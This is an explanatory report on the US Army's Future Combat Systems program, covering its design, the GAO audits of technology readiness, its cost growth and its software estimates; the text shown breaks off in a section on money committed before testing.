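# The Army's Future Combat Systems and Its Lessons for Government-Directed AI

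## Future Combat Systems: what the Army planned and how it ended

Future Combat Systems (FCS) was a United States Army program that ran from 2003 to 2009. It aimed to create a new kind of brigade, a fighting unit of a few thousand soldiers, with new armored vehicles, drones, ground robots and sensors that would work together over one wireless network. It was the largest program to develop and buy equipment that the Army had ever planned. When development began, the Army expected to spend about $92 billion. By early 2009 the estimate had risen to $159 billion. The Department of Defense cancelled the program that year, before the Army had equipped a single brigade.

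In 2010 the Army asked RAND, a nonprofit research institution, to work out what it should learn from the failure. RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012) concluded that the Army's intent had been largely right but that the execution ran into far too many difficulties. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had to report on FCS every year while the program was running. Both sources bear on what happens when an agency fixes its demands and its deadline before anyone knows whether the technology can meet them, a question governments now face with artificial intelligence.

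### Information in place of armor

FCS grew out of a mismatch in the Army of the 1990s. *Defense Acquisitions*, a GAO director's testimony to a Senate subcommittee (Francis, 2005), described heavy forces that had the firepower but took too long to deploy, and light forces that could deploy quickly but lacked firepower. This mismatch embarrassed the Army during the 1999 Kosovo war, when it drew criticism for its slow deployment to Albania and the air campaign ended without any Army unit going into combat. General Eric Shinseki became Army Chief of Staff less than two weeks after the war ended. In October 1999 he announced that the Army would become able to put a combat brigade anywhere in the world in 96 hours, a division in 120 hours and five divisions in 30 days.

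An Abrams tank weighs more than 60 tons. The Army wanted its new vehicles to weigh under 20, light enough for a C-130, a propeller-driven transport plane that can use short airstrips. It also wanted them to be as deadly as the tanks they replaced and as safe for their crews. No armor known at the time was light enough for these vehicles and could also stop a tank shell, so the Army looked for other ways to protect the crews.

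GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009), published a month before the Secretary of Defense announced the cancellation, describes the answer as a set of layers. The crew would first avoid being shot at by using drones and sensors to find the enemy before the enemy found them. If the enemy still fired a missile or grenade, an "active protection system" on the vehicle would detect it and fire a small warhead to destroy it in flight. Armor would have to stop only what got through. The Army's slogan for the first layer was "see first, understand first, act first, and finish decisively". For example, a drone might spot a tank behind a hill, the network would pass the tank's position to a cannon some miles away, and the cannon would fire before the tank's crew knew anyone was there.

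The idea is coherent, and GAO never dismissed it, but it depends heavily on the network. Francis called this the linchpin of the whole design, since the vehicles could be small and light only if the information was good and fast. A crew that lost its connection because of jamming, hills or bad weather would be in a light vehicle without the information that was supposed to make up for its thinner armor. Congress eventually ordered the Secretary of Defense to determine how far the network could degrade before the crews' chances of survival fell significantly.

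The demands also conflicted with each other. As Francis pointed out, a more powerful weapon tends to make a vehicle heavier, and extra protective devices make it more complicated and so less reliable. The program's size made these conflicts harder to resolve. A brigade's network might need as many as 5,000 radios or other nodes. The Army expected to need at least 34 million lines of software, about twice as many as the Joint Strike Fighter, until then the largest defense software effort. FCS also relied on as many as 157 other systems, including new military radios, that separate programs were developing on their own schedules.

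### The parts, and who was to control them

The Army's shorthand for the design was "18+1+1", which a white paper by the U.S. Army (2006) defined as 18 individual systems, plus the network, plus the soldier. RAND's descriptions of the individual systems suggest that the brigade would have been less autonomous than the Army's frequent emphasis on robots might imply.

| Part | Purpose | Control |
|---|---|---|
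| Eight manned ground vehicles | Tank-like gun vehicle, infantry carrier, cannon, mortar, reconnaissance, command, medical, and recovery and repair | Manned: a crew on board |
| Four classes of drone | Reconnaissance and targeting for units from platoon (smallest drone) to brigade (largest) | No crew on board; soldiers on foot were to fly the smallest by remote control |
| Small Unmanned Ground Vehicle | A 29-pound robot to look inside buildings and tunnels | Remote control by one soldier, with a video-game controller |
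| MULE | A 2.5-ton robot, in versions that carried loads, cleared mines or carried weapons | Partly autonomous driving, with a soldier able to take over |
| Armed Robotic Vehicle | A larger armed robot for assault and reconnaissance | Partly autonomous driving, with a soldier able to take over |
| Unattended ground sensors | Detecting people and vehicles by sound, vibration, heat or radiation | Automatic sensing; the devices stayed where soldiers put them |
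| Non-Line of Sight Launch System | A box of 15 missiles that soldiers could leave in place | Remote firing; one type of missile could guide itself to a target |
| Intelligent Munitions System | A munition for use without a soldier beside it | Unattended |

Eight of the 18 systems were manned vehicles meant to replace the Army's tanks, infantry carriers and howitzers. Among the unmanned systems, only the MULE and the Armed Robotic Vehicle were meant to drive themselves over open ground. Both would use the Autonomous Navigation System, a package of cameras, other sensors and software. Kenyon, in *Signal* magazine, described it as letting vehicles recognize and follow paths, or follow other vehicles, with little human supervision. The Army also had the system in mind for the manned vehicles, according to *Autonomous Navigation System*, a project page by Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute,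 one of the developers.

This autonomy was limited at first. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) described a demonstration the Army had planned for fiscal year 2003, in which a robot would follow a lead vehicle at a distance of up to one kilometer, with some ability to steer around obstacles and with remote control as a backup. Finding a way alone is much harder than following a vehicle, as a public contest soon showed. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited teams to send driverless vehicles over a 150-mile course. Tanner's *Robotic Combat Developments* (2019) reports that in 2004, the year after FCS entered full development, none of the 15 entrants finished and the best covered 7.4 miles. In 2005, five of 23 finished. The field was moving quickly, but the Army had written self-driving robots into its plans before any driverless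 vehicle had completed such a course.

Some of the more demanding automation in FCS was in the network rather than the robots. The Army's list of critical technologies, the new ones FCS needed to meet its requirements, included software to merge reports from many sensors into one picture, help recognize targets, and match each target with the weapon best placed to hit it. People would still have commanded the brigade, but they would have relied on software to know what was out there, and in a lightly armored vehicle an error could be fatal. Autonomy was only part of FCS, which was mostly an attempt to build light vehicles and a very large mobile network at the same time.

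### How a US weapon program normally runs

A weapon program begins with requirements, written statements of what the system must do. Many give two figures, a threshold for the minimum acceptable performance and an objective for the performance the military would like. Engineers then work on the technologies and compare designs. If the results look good enough, the program comes up for Milestone B, the Pentagon's decision to start full development. This step matters most in the FCS story because it turns ideas under study into a program with a baseline for cost, schedule and performance.

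Next comes the preliminary design review, which checks whether the design is ready for detailed work and can meet the requirements within the planned cost and time. The later critical design review checks whether the design is stable enough to build and test. At Milestone C, the Pentagon decides whether to start production in small numbers. Soldiers then try the equipment in realistic conditions before the Pentagon decides on full-rate production. The process puts checks before spending because mistakes cost more to fix as a program goes on.

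RAND collected the dates that the Army set for these steps, first in 2003 and again after the second of two reorganizations.

| Step | Army's plan in 2003 | Army's plan in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone B | May 2003 | Done in May 2003 |
| Preliminary design review | December 2004 | April 2009 |
| Critical design review | March 2006 | April 2011 |
| Milestone C | February 2008 | April 2013 |
| First battalion, about a third of a brigade, ready for use | December 2010 | August 2015 |
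| Operational test | June 2012 | September 2016 |
| Decision on full-rate production | June 2013 | February 2017 |

Over four years of work, the Milestone C production decision slipped by more than five years. The program as a whole completed its preliminary design review in 2009 but went no further, so nearly all the evidence about FCS concerns development, and nobody knows how a complete FCS brigade would have performed.

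### Technology readiness levels

The Pentagon uses technology readiness levels (TRLs), a scale devised by NASA, to decide whether a technology is ready for Milestone B. The levels run from 1, where researchers have observed and reported a basic principle, to 9, where the finished system has worked in real missions. The dispute over FCS was mostly about levels 5, 6 and 7.

Suppose a company invents a bicycle lamp that takes its power from the turning wheel.

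- **TRL 5:** The generator, wiring and bulb work together on a laboratory bench, with a motor turning the wheel and a hose supplying the rain. The parts do their job, but they do not yet have the size or shape of a product.
- **TRL 6:** The company has built a prototype lamp close to its final form and fixed it to a bicycle on rollers, in a chamber that imitates cold, wet and vibration. In GAO's terms this is a test in a "relevant environment".
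- **TRL 7:** A lamp at or near the final design is on a bicycle that somebody rides to work through the winter. This is an "operational environment", with potholes and mud that nobody arranged.

GAO considered the step from level 6 to level 7 substantial. Problems often arise when engineers try to make a device fit the space, weight and electric power limits of its machine, and GAO noted that leading commercial firms count this work as part of developing the technology. The Army's engineers regarded anything beyond level 6 as integration, to be handled during system development. This difference is serious for a vehicle with a strict weight limit, because a protection system that works well at twice the permitted weight still doesn't meet the vehicle's requirements.

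GAO held that critical technologies should reach technology readiness level 7 before full development starts, and the Defense Department preferred this in its policy. The rule in force by 2012 was somewhat looser, according to RAND. The law required level 6 at Milestone B but allowed waivers for critical national security needs, and the Pentagon expected level 7 at Milestone C. FCS met neither standard in May 2003, when most of its critical technologies were still below level 6.

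### From the 1999 vision to cancellation

RAND's history gives these dates for the main events.

- **October 12, 1999:** General Shinseki announces his vision of a lighter and faster Army.
- **February 2000:** The Army and DARPA agree to develop FCS together, with DARPA in charge and Milestone B planned for fiscal year 2006. In May, four industry teams receive agreements to produce competing designs.
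- **Autumn 2001:** The Army begins planning to bring Milestone B forward by three years.
- **March 2002:** DARPA and the Army choose Boeing, in partnership with the company SAIC, as lead systems integrator, a contractor that helps to define and manage the whole program on the government's behalf.
- **May 17, 2003:** The Pentagon approves the program's first official baseline, three days after the Milestone B review. FCS passes from DARPA to the Army and enters full development with 13 or 14 of its 18 systems, depending on how one counts the versions of the robots. The Army puts off the rest for lack of money.
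- **July 21, 2004:** The Army announces the first restructuring. It restores the postponed systems, adds about four years to the schedule and plans "spin-outs", early pieces of FCS equipment for units already in service.
- **January 11, 2007:** A memorandum from the Army's acquisition chief sets out the second restructuring, which cuts the program to 14 systems.
- **April 6, 2009:** Secretary of Defense Robert Gates announces that he will cancel the manned vehicles and restructure what remains.
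- **June 23, 2009:** A Pentagon memorandum formally ends FCS.

The 2007 cuts affected the program's unmanned systems most. The Army stopped work on two of the four classes of drone, moved the Intelligent Munitions System out of the program and returned the large Armed Robotic Vehicle to its research laboratories. RAND judged that these changes removed most of the program's robotic assault and reconnaissance capability. The Army kept all eight manned vehicles and the network they depended on.

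After the cancellation, some of the smaller equipment went into a successor program for infantry brigades, and the Army began planning a new Ground Combat Vehicle. RAND puts spending on FCS before cancellation at around $14 billion. That is less than a tenth of the projected $159 billion, because the Army had not yet begun to buy the equipment for the 15 planned brigades.

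## The yearly audits: were the technologies ready?

Most of what the public knows about the state of FCS technology comes from GAO, which had been reporting on the program since August 2003. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2006 required it to do so every year. The main reports came out each March from 2006, about a third of the way through development, to 2009, a month before the cancellation.

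### How GAO worked

The auditors read the Army's requirements, schedules, technology assessments and plans for reducing risk, sat in on design reviews, and watched demonstrations, but did not test any equipment themselves. They interviewed the program's managers, Boeing and other contractors, the Pentagon's cost and testing offices, and the Army command that represented future users. By 2009 they were also interviewing the Army Evaluation Task Force, a unit that tried out early FCS equipment. Pentagon officials then commented on a draft, and GAO made some changes and printed the Pentagon's formal reply.

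The technology figures therefore came from the Army, and the auditors compiled them. A program office has reasons to rate its own work generously, so any errors probably ran toward optimism. Auditors who work from documents are also unlikely to find a fault that nobody has recorded or mentioned to them. Their comparisons of a program's forecasts with its later reports are more reliable. In 2003 the Army expected all the critical technologies to reach TRL 6 by 2006. GAO found that 73 percent had done so by July 2007, and four technologies still fell short in January 2009.

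GAO judged these figures against a model it had drawn from leading commercial companies, with three "knowledge points". At the first, when development starts, the developer should have the technologies, time and money to meet the requirements. At the second, about halfway through, the design should be stable and able to perform as required. By the third, the production decision, realistic testing should have shown that the product works and the factory can make it at the planned cost and quality. A delay at the first point delays the other two.

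The auditors demanded TRL 7 because GAO had found that development costs grew by an average of 34.9 percent in programs that began with immature technologies, compared with 4.8 percent in programs that began with mature ones. That comparison supports the standard but doesn't prove it, because the more ambitious programs probably had both more immature technology and more ways to overrun.

### Counting the critical technologies

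| Ratings as of | TRL 7 or above | TRL 6 | TRL 5 or below | Technologies rated | Share at TRL 6 or above | Independent review of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2003 | 0 | 10 | 42 | 52 | 19% | Yes |
| March 2006 report | 0 | 18 | 31 | 49 | 37% | Yes |
| August 2006 | 1 | 34 | 11 | 46 | 76% | No |
| July 2007 | 2 | 30 | 12 | 44 | 73% | No |
| January 2009 | 3 | 37 | 4 | 44 | 91% | Incomplete: 13 ratings still waiting |

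The number of technologies that met the Army's preferred standard, TRL 6, rose from 10 of 52 to 40 of 44. The number that met the auditors' standard, TRL 7, rose from none to three of 44, or 7 percent, in almost six years.

The list also shrank by eight, which makes the final percentage look better. Counting the eight missing technologies as immature gives 40 mature technologies out of 52, or 77 percent. This is a little rough because eight is only the net change. The technology-by-technology list in the 2009 report has 54 numbered entries, ten of them without a rating, so at least two must have been added or split off from others after 2003.

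Three of the ten unrated entries concern ways of telling friend from foe: from fixed-wing aircraft to the ground, from the ground to the air, and from the ground to individual soldiers. The others are a relay for unmanned systems, rapid assessment of battle damage, sensors to predict when equipment will need maintenance, water purification, resource allocation in mine clearing, guidance for a precision mortar round, and power distribution.

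The reasons for dropping them varied, and GAO recorded only some. In 2006 an Army working group recommended removing three technologies because they were not unique or novel applications and so did not meet the Pentagon's definition of "critical". The unmanned relay, which reviewers had rated TRL 5, left the list at about that time. GAO had earlier counted five others that the Army no longer monitored, although the Army or another service was still developing them. FCS might still need such a technology after it left the list.

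Pruning sometimes lowered the Army's score slightly. Mortar guidance and power distribution were both rated TRL 6 in 2006 but were gone by the following year. If all ten unrated entries count as immature, 40 of the 54 technologies, or 74 percent, had reached TRL 6 in 2009. If mortar guidance and power distribution keep their old ratings, the total is 42, or 78 percent. The Army made real progress, though less than the 91 percent figure suggests.

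### How a technology got its rating

The biggest jump in the table, from 37 to 76 percent, came between two consecutive reports that used different raters. An independent team had put 18 technologies at TRL 6 and expected the number to reach 22 during 2006. The program office then rated 35 at TRL 6 or above, and nobody outside the Army reviewed the result. Some technologies had gone straight from TRL 4, a rough assembly of parts in a laboratory, to TRL 6. One was the ducted fan, an enclosed propeller that was to lift the smallest drone. Army technology officials told GAO that a single demonstration in demanding conditions had convinced the Army's leaders.

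They may have been right about the fan, which kept its rating. But four of the network technologies that rose to TRL 6 in 2006 later went back to TRL 5. In 2007, the Army lowered the ratings of two that belonged to WIN-T, a separate Army program for linking units on the move to higher headquarters. By January 2009, it had also lowered the ratings of the mobile network's protocols and the wideband waveform, the signal format that was to carry most of the data.

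The active protection system, meant to shoot down incoming rockets, had a similar history. The Army rated it at TRL 6 in 2006 based on one design, but then chose a different one, from Raytheon, that was at TRL 5. By early 2008 GAO had counted seven technologies whose ratings had fallen at some point since 2003, and eight that were no more mature than at the start.

Over the next 18 months, the ratings of ten technologies rose to TRL 6 and those of two fell below it. The ten included the active protection system, its warning sensor, the lightweight armor and the protection against mines. The warning sensor rose two levels, though a year earlier the Army had not expected it to reach TRL 6 until 2010.

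Two of these promotions depended on what the Army was rating. The active protection system was originally required to defeat long-range anti-tank missiles. According to GAO, the Army put off demonstrating that ability until 2011 or 2012, demonstrated the system against short-range threats in late 2008, and declared TRL 6. The first of four planned versions of the armor also reached TRL 6, but the Army intended to use it only in prototypes. The version for the first production vehicles was to be 25 percent lighter than the second version, and the Army did not expect it to reach TRL 6 until 2012. A January 2009 rating of TRL 6 for lightweight armor was therefore accurate for the prototype armor but did not apply to the armor planned for production vehicles.

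In 2008, outside reviewers also cautioned the Army about three technologies that it believed had demonstrated TRL 6: the mobile network protocols, the wideband waveform, and the vehicle radio from the Joint Tactical Radio System (JTRS), another separate program. JTRS managers told GAO that three technologies inside their radios were too immature for the whole radio to count as TRL 6, which was the Army's rating at the time.

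In early 2009, another 13 ratings of TRL 6 still needed independent validation. If the reviewers had rejected all 13, the share of mature technologies would have fallen from 91 to 61 percent. That was unlikely, but in 2007 reviewers had lowered the rating for the guidance of a tank-gun munition and restored it only after the Army supplied more evidence.

### What a percentage leaves out

The four critical technologies still at TRL 5 in January 2009 were the mobile network protocols, the wideband waveform, software to keep aircraft and munitions out of each other's way, and a small engine for the lightest drone. The light vehicles depended on the network, and the first two technologies were part of its foundation.

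Small shortfalls can also compound. GAO asked what would happen to the crews if the network, the active protection and the armor each performed 10 percent worse than planned, but it did not attempt an answer. As an invented example, suppose each layer stops 80 percent of the attacks that reach it, and the layers fail independently. Then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent of attacks, get through to the crew. If each layer performs 10 percent worse, it stops 72 percent, and 0.28 × 0.28 × 0.28, or 2.2 percent, get through, which nearly triples the crew's risk.

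The Army's forecast for reaching TRL 7 was hard to believe. It expected six technologies to be at that level by the critical design review in 2011 and all 44 by the production decision in 2013. The program had taken almost six years to bring three technologies to TRL 7, and it would have had to bring another 38 there in two years. The Army's engineers had also told GAO that they stopped tracking a technology once it reached TRL 6, so the program was not measuring progress toward TRL 7, which most of its technologies had yet to reach.

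### Where the designs fell short

Readiness levels describe technologies one at a time. The auditors also compared the emerging designs with the Army's requirements.

The Small Unmanned Ground Vehicle, the robot for searching buildings and tunnels, had to run for six hours between battery changes at any temperature from minus 25 to 120 degrees Fahrenheit. GAO reported that it fell short at every temperature, lasting 5.4 hours in the best conditions. It also had to survive storage at minus 60 degrees, where its motor lubricant decomposed and its battery became useless. The Army's solution was to store the batteries separately. The robot had its preliminary design review in October 2008 and moved into detailed design still short of the six-hour requirement.

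The MULE, the 2.5-ton robot, was too heavy. Its preliminary design review in December 2007 identified critical problems with reducing its weight, and the Army took ten months to close the issue.

The manned vehicles had a bigger weight problem. The Army first relaxed its 20-ton limit to accept about 19 tons for a lightly armored vehicle and 24 with armor added on arrival, but found that this did not protect the crew well enough. By 2007 the designs weighed between 27 and 29 tons, which made the larger C-17 the practical way to move them. Program officials told GAO they were considering about 950 ideas for saving weight. The extra weight also affected the engine, suspension and tracks, so engineers could not treat it separately from the rest of the design.

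Batteries were a problem here too. The Army wanted crews in the manned vehicles to be able to watch an area for several hours with the engines off. Its analyses suggested that existing batteries would last less than an hour, and it began looking at which equipment the crews could do without.

Some fixes moved a problem to another machine. When the Army cut two classes of drone in 2007, it planned to give one of their jobs, pointing a laser at targets, to the smallest drone. Army officials told GAO that the smallest drone would then need a more powerful engine, but a soldier still had to be able to carry the drone in a backpack. Even before this change, the drone needed a small, light, fuel-efficient engine that burned heavy fuel, and no such engine existed. The small engine still at TRL 5 in 2009 was the one for this drone.

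The most damaging gap was in the radios. At a network design review in November 2008, the Army recognized that the JTRS radios, WIN-T and the waveforms fell significantly short of what FCS needed. Army officials told GAO that the radios and waveforms would not fully meet the requirements until about 2017 or 2018, even if they got extra money and development succeeded. The Army planned to have its first FCS battalion ready during 2015, so by its own estimate the battalion would have gone into service two or three years before its communications worked as specified.

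Engineers hold preliminary design reviews partly to find gaps like these, and they usually close many of them by trading one requirement against another. A robot that runs for 5.4 hours may still be useful. The timing troubled the auditors. A program following their model would have held this review at or near the start of development, in 2003, when changing a requirement was still cheap. FCS was instead still revising its requirements while other teams were building to them.

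GAO examined five of the program's 52 major software packages, and the developers reported that the requirements they received were vague, late or missing. As a result, the developers of four of the five had to redo work or postpone features, and delays in one package then held up others. By 2009, the estimate of the total amount of software had roughly tripled to more than 100 million lines, partly because it now counted operating-system software that earlier estimates had left out.

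### A network of thirty radios

The network was to be "mobile" and "ad hoc", meaning that moving vehicles, drones and soldiers would pass messages to one another by radio without fixed towers. Each radio in such a network spends some of its time relaying other radios' traffic, so performance falls as the network grows. Engineers can therefore learn little from a small test about how a large network will behave.

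By early 2009 the Army had tested the network with only 30 of the 5,000 nodes that a full brigade might need, so predicting the brigade's performance from the test meant extrapolating by a factor of more than 160. GAO concluded that the final performance was difficult to predict. A stronger conclusion seems unjustified, since the test did not show that the network would fail. The first large trial was due in fiscal year 2012, after the critical design review and about a year before the production decision. By then the Army would already have settled the designs of the vehicles that depended on the network.

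The Army knew that the network was risky. In 2007 its list of technical risks included a high probability that the network would be unable to guarantee delivery of the most valuable information. The Army also thought the design would probably need more radio frequencies than would be available, and it worried about signal delays between the unmanned vehicles and the soldiers operating them. The program manager told GAO that the Army still had a lot to learn about building such a network.

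The concept behind the brigade, seeing and striking first, had been tested even less. The Army had connected some people, sensors and vehicles in the field and passed information between them. It had shown some basic abilities of the drones, robots and manned vehicles separately. It had not tried to demonstrate the full sequence, and it had no plan to do so before the Pentagon's 2009 review of the program. Congress had told the Secretary of Defense to determine whether "actual demonstrations, rather than simulations" had shown that the concept would work. The Pentagon's criteria for the review included delivering 22 small robots and building five early cannon prototypes. GAO pointed out that none of the criteria addressed whether the concept worked.

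### What the Army disputed

The Army's main objection was to the standard of TRL 7. Program officials classed the later work as integration and said they did not need even TRL 6 until the critical design review in 2011. The objection has some merit. Nobody can put a radio into its final place in a vehicle before the vehicle has a design, so strictly requiring TRL 7 at the start can be circular for a completely new machine. Pentagon policy also accepted TRL 6 as a minimum, and in 2006 Congress chose TRL 6 as the test for the 2009 review.

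The auditors had two good answers to the argument that TRL 6 was enough to start with. First, the Pentagon's process put integration in the first half of development, but FCS had left it to the second half, where it would compete with testing for time and money. Second, some technologies that had reached TRL 6 still carried serious risks. Engines, for example, had shown the required power for their size, but not at the power levels that the manned vehicles needed. The batteries were also at TRL 6, but the Army had yet to demonstrate their lifetime, cooling or safety. GAO was right that this work remained, whether it counts as technology development or integration, and that it could force further changes to the requirements.

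The Army had also been running simulations since 2003, which suggested that an FCS brigade would cover more ground and finish its missions faster than existing units, and survive at least as well. On that basis, the command representing the users expected FCS to be at least as good as the current force, but its official told GAO that the true capability would remain unknown until the Army had tested real equipment. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that had studied the program, warned that simulations of such systems almost certainly miss important aspects of live behavior. A simulated network performs as well as its designers assume, and the FCS network's performance was the assumption most in doubt.

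Army generals rejected the 2009 report, but the Pentagon's formal reply was much milder. The Pentagon agreed with all five recommendations, including one that whatever program emerged from the review should follow the department's policy on mature technology. Its objections concerned limits on the 2010 budget, the legal description of Boeing's role, and how much testing should come before the first small production run. In the printed letter, it did not challenge the technology ratings, which the Army had supplied.

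This was a change from 2006, when the Pentagon refused to limit its commitment to FCS and judged the program's strategy viable. GAO complained then that FCS was being judged by its own markers, which would become harder to fail as the program adjusted them and spent more money. The active protection system reached TRL 6 with the long-range threat put off until later, which suggests that the complaint was reasonable.

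RAND argued more broadly that TRLs serve ambitious programs badly, and the FCS figures give this view some support. The Army rated the mobile network protocols at TRL 6 in both 2006 and 2007, although even by 2009 its tests had used only 30 nodes. TRL 6 requires a test in a "relevant environment", and for a network of thousands of radios, the number of radios is surely part of the environment. The scale was also designed for individual technologies, so it has no level for 44 of them working together, which was the main thing FCS had to prove.

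This weakness would have made FCS look more ready than it was, so it does not help the Army's case. The harder question is whether an ambitious program should do its inventing in research or in development. Requiring TRL 7 at the start would have kept the network, the active protection system and the light armor out of full development in 2003, and there was no FCS without them. Army leaders had started early on purpose, partly to change the Army's culture, and they believed they could manage the risks. The auditors replied that discovery is unpredictable and so belongs in research, before an agency has fixed a schedule around it. They did not fault the Army's engineers for being slow, and in 2009 GAO wrote that the program's difficulties revealed its immaturity and should not be a basis for criticism. GAO judged that if everything went as planned that year, FCS would be about ready to enter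 the development phase it had entered in 2003.

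## Cost estimates and money committed before testing

Immature technology also makes a program's cost hard to estimate. When FCS entered development in 2003, nobody knew what the vehicles would weigh, how the network would work or how much software it would need, so every cost estimate depended on assumptions about them. In both 2003 and 2006, the Pentagon's Cost Analysis Improvement Group (CAIG), which estimates the cost of weapon programs independently of the services that run them, produced higher estimates than the Army did.

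### The estimates side by side

These are the main estimates, in billions of dollars, as GAO reported them in 2008. The last row comes from an Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) study of development costs alone.

| Estimate | Systems | Development (2003 dollars) | Production (2003 dollars) | Total (2003 dollars) | Total including inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, May 2003 | 14 | 18.1 | 59.1 | 77.2 | 91.4 |
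| CAIG, 2003 | 14 | – | – | 101.1 | – |
| Army, December 2005 | 18 | 26.4 | 92.8 | 119.2 | 163.7 |
| CAIG, May 2006 | 18, some in larger numbers | 31.8–44.0 | 118.7 | 150.5–162.7 | 203.3–233.9 |
| Army, December 2006 | 14 | 25.1 | 87.5 | 112.6 | 160.9 |
| IDA, April 2007 | 14 | About 38.1 | – | – | – |

Press reports gave even larger estimates because they included the cost of operating the brigades as well as developing and building them. *Internal review finds cost of Army future combat program soaring* (Government Executive, 2006) reported that estimates of the total cost had risen from $175 billion to $300 billion in three years. The $300 billion estimate came from a CAIG review ordered by Congress, which withheld $150 million in research money until the review was finished.

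### Inflation, added scope and real growth

The Army's own estimate of the total cost of Future Combat Systems rose from $91.4 billion in 2003 to $160.9 billion at the end of 2006, an increase of $69.5 billion. In 2003 dollars, the increase was $35.4 billion. The other $34.1 billion was a larger allowance for inflation. Part of that allowance was due to delay, since the Army had pushed production back and then stretched it over four more years, and would therefore buy vehicles later at higher prices.

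In its *Army Assessment of Congressional Budget Office Study* (2006), the Army also attributed the real growth to its enlargement of the program in 2004, and argued that costs had since been steady at about $120 billion in 2003 dollars. Both statements fit the table. But in 2007 the Army dropped four systems, leaving essentially the 14 it had started with, and its estimate fell by only $6.6 billion. If adding four systems had caused the whole $42 billion rise, dropping them should have removed most of it.

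This test is imperfect because the Army also decided to buy the brigades more slowly, which raised the price of each one and offset much of the saving. Still, GAO calculated that the Army's estimate had grown by about 46 percent, after inflation, for essentially the same set of systems. Over the same period, the Army had relaxed its requirements for those systems, notably the requirement that the vehicles fit on a C-130.

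The CAIG had come much closer in 2003. Its first estimate was 31 percent above the Army's, but by the end of 2006 the Army's own figure was 11 percent above the CAIG's first estimate. Independent estimates are still partly guesses when they are made before the technology exists.

Cost estimates were still rising in 2009. The Army told GAO that its $159 billion estimate was no longer valid and that it was considering asking for about $2 billion more for development and $17 billion more for production. Giving early FCS equipment to 43 infantry brigades would add another $21 billion. These additions would bring the total to about $200 billion, excluding the separate radio programs the network depended on. The $159 billion would have equipped only a third of the active Army.

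### Why the independent estimates were higher

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes spending for Congress, explained in *The Army's Future Combat Systems Program and Alternatives* (2006) that it could not independently estimate the cost of a brigade's equipment because the Army had not fully defined some of the parts. It instead looked at how much costs had grown in earlier weapon programs after they entered full development. Development costs had grown by between 16 and just over 70 percent and production costs by between 11 and about 70 percent, with ground vehicles at the high end. CBO concluded that FCS might cost about 60 percent more than the Army then expected, which would mean $13 billion to $16 billion a year at the planned rate of production instead of $8 billion to $10 billion.

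Even the lower range was a large expense for the Army. CBO projected that FCS would take about half of the Army's procurement budget in 2015 and at least 40 percent through 2025, whereas purchases of ground combat vehicles had peaked at 20 percent in the 1980s. The Army called the large share "necessary, true and desirable" because FCS was replacing so much of its equipment at once. It rejected the projection of further cost growth, arguing that past overruns came from buying weapons one at a time, a practice that FCS had abandoned. That was a reason to doubt the historical average, but the Army had no record of its new method working on a program this large.

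The Army's and the CAIG's 2006 estimates are not directly comparable because they covered different purchases. The CAIG included extra equipment that it thought a brigade needed for its full capability, but the Army had not approved or funded that equipment. GAO reported that the Army had been considering a larger purchase, with more drones and sensors and two new systems, which would have raised its estimate to about $208 billion. That figure is within the CAIG's range. If the two sets of additions were similar, the Army and the CAIG were not far apart on production costs.

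The CAIG's estimate of development costs was 20 to 67 percent above the Army's, and IDA's was about 50 percent above the Army's. The CAIG allowed for several more years of work, a larger staff and the risk that the new military radios would be late. IDA expected $13 billion of extra cost from software work that the Army had not planned, rework after operational testing, and getting all the systems to work together. Both thought the Army had underestimated the software.

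The Army replied that the independent estimates included work outside the program's plan and that it could not fund work it had not planned. This was accurate, but the dispute was over whether the plan left out necessary work. IDA expected at least one more round of testing and fixing than the Army had scheduled. Program officials answered that IDA gave them no credit for integrating the systems in phases, which should catch problems early. They also acknowledged that the overlapping phases assumed success.

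The Army could have shown how certain its cost estimate was by attaching a confidence level, meaning the probability that the true cost would be no higher than the estimate. Program officials told GAO that this was difficult because the budget kept changing and the requirements were undefined. GAO noted that confidence levels exist to capture that kind of uncertainty. GAO had listed a realistic cost estimate as a missing element in 2006, and the Army still had no firm basis for one in 2009.

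### The software

Software was supposed to control about 95 percent of FCS's functions. In 2003 the Army expected to need 33.7 million lines of code. By early 2007 the estimate was 63.8 million, by early 2008 about 95 million, and by 2009 more than 100 million.

The number of lines is a poor guide to cost, because most of them already existed. GAO broke down the 63.8 million lines as follows:

- **New code:** 12.2 million lines, or 19 percent
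- **Code reused from other military systems:** 14.6 million lines, or 23 percent
- **Commercial software:** 36.9 million lines, or 58 percent

The Army considered the new code the hard part. As early as 2003, the CAIG concluded that the Army was underestimating the work of adapting existing software. A program official partly agreed, telling the auditors that military programs often overstate how much code they can reuse and understate how hard commercial software is to adapt.

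An invented example shows how much the estimate depends on the effort needed to adapt existing code. If adapting a line takes a tenth of the effort of writing a new one, the 51.5 million existing lines are equivalent to about 5 million new ones, and the whole job is equivalent to writing about 17 million. If adapting a line takes a quarter of the effort, the whole job is equivalent to writing about 25 million. The estimate rises by more than 40 percent although the number of lines is the same, and nobody can be sure which ratio is right before the first attempts at integration.

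The program's own risk charts suggested that its software estimates could be low by as much as 70 percent. The early overruns were smaller, with the first software package 6 percent larger than projected and the second 17 percent larger. Part of the threefold growth in software size came from including operating-system software that earlier counts had left out, so the work did not triple.

It surely added some, though, and funding did not grow to match. In 2009 Army officials told GAO that software development was capped at about $2.6 billion and that they had therefore been putting off some planned capabilities to later packages. The last 10 percent of the software, which program officials considered the most difficult, was already scheduled for October 2013, several months after the production decision.

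### Spending ahead of knowledge

GAO's three knowledge points are also a rule for when to commit money, because each stage of a program costs far more than the one before. The table compares the Army's plan with the dates GAO's model implied for a program starting in 2003.

| Knowledge point | What the program should have shown | GAO's model | Army's plan for FCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements matched to resources, confirmed by a preliminary design review | 2003, at the start of development | Preliminary design review in 2009 |
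| 2 | A stable design, with at least 90 percent of engineering drawings ready at the critical design review | 2008, about midway | Critical design review in 2011 |
| 3 | A proven product and a factory able to build it | 2013, at the production decision | After the production decision |

FCS was running its stages at the same time instead of in order, which acquisition specialists call concurrency. The Army was still inventing some technologies while it designed the vehicles, and it planned to pay for factories before it had finished the designs. The money would have gone out in this order:

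1. **2009:** The Army reaches the preliminary design review with about 60 percent of its development money spent.
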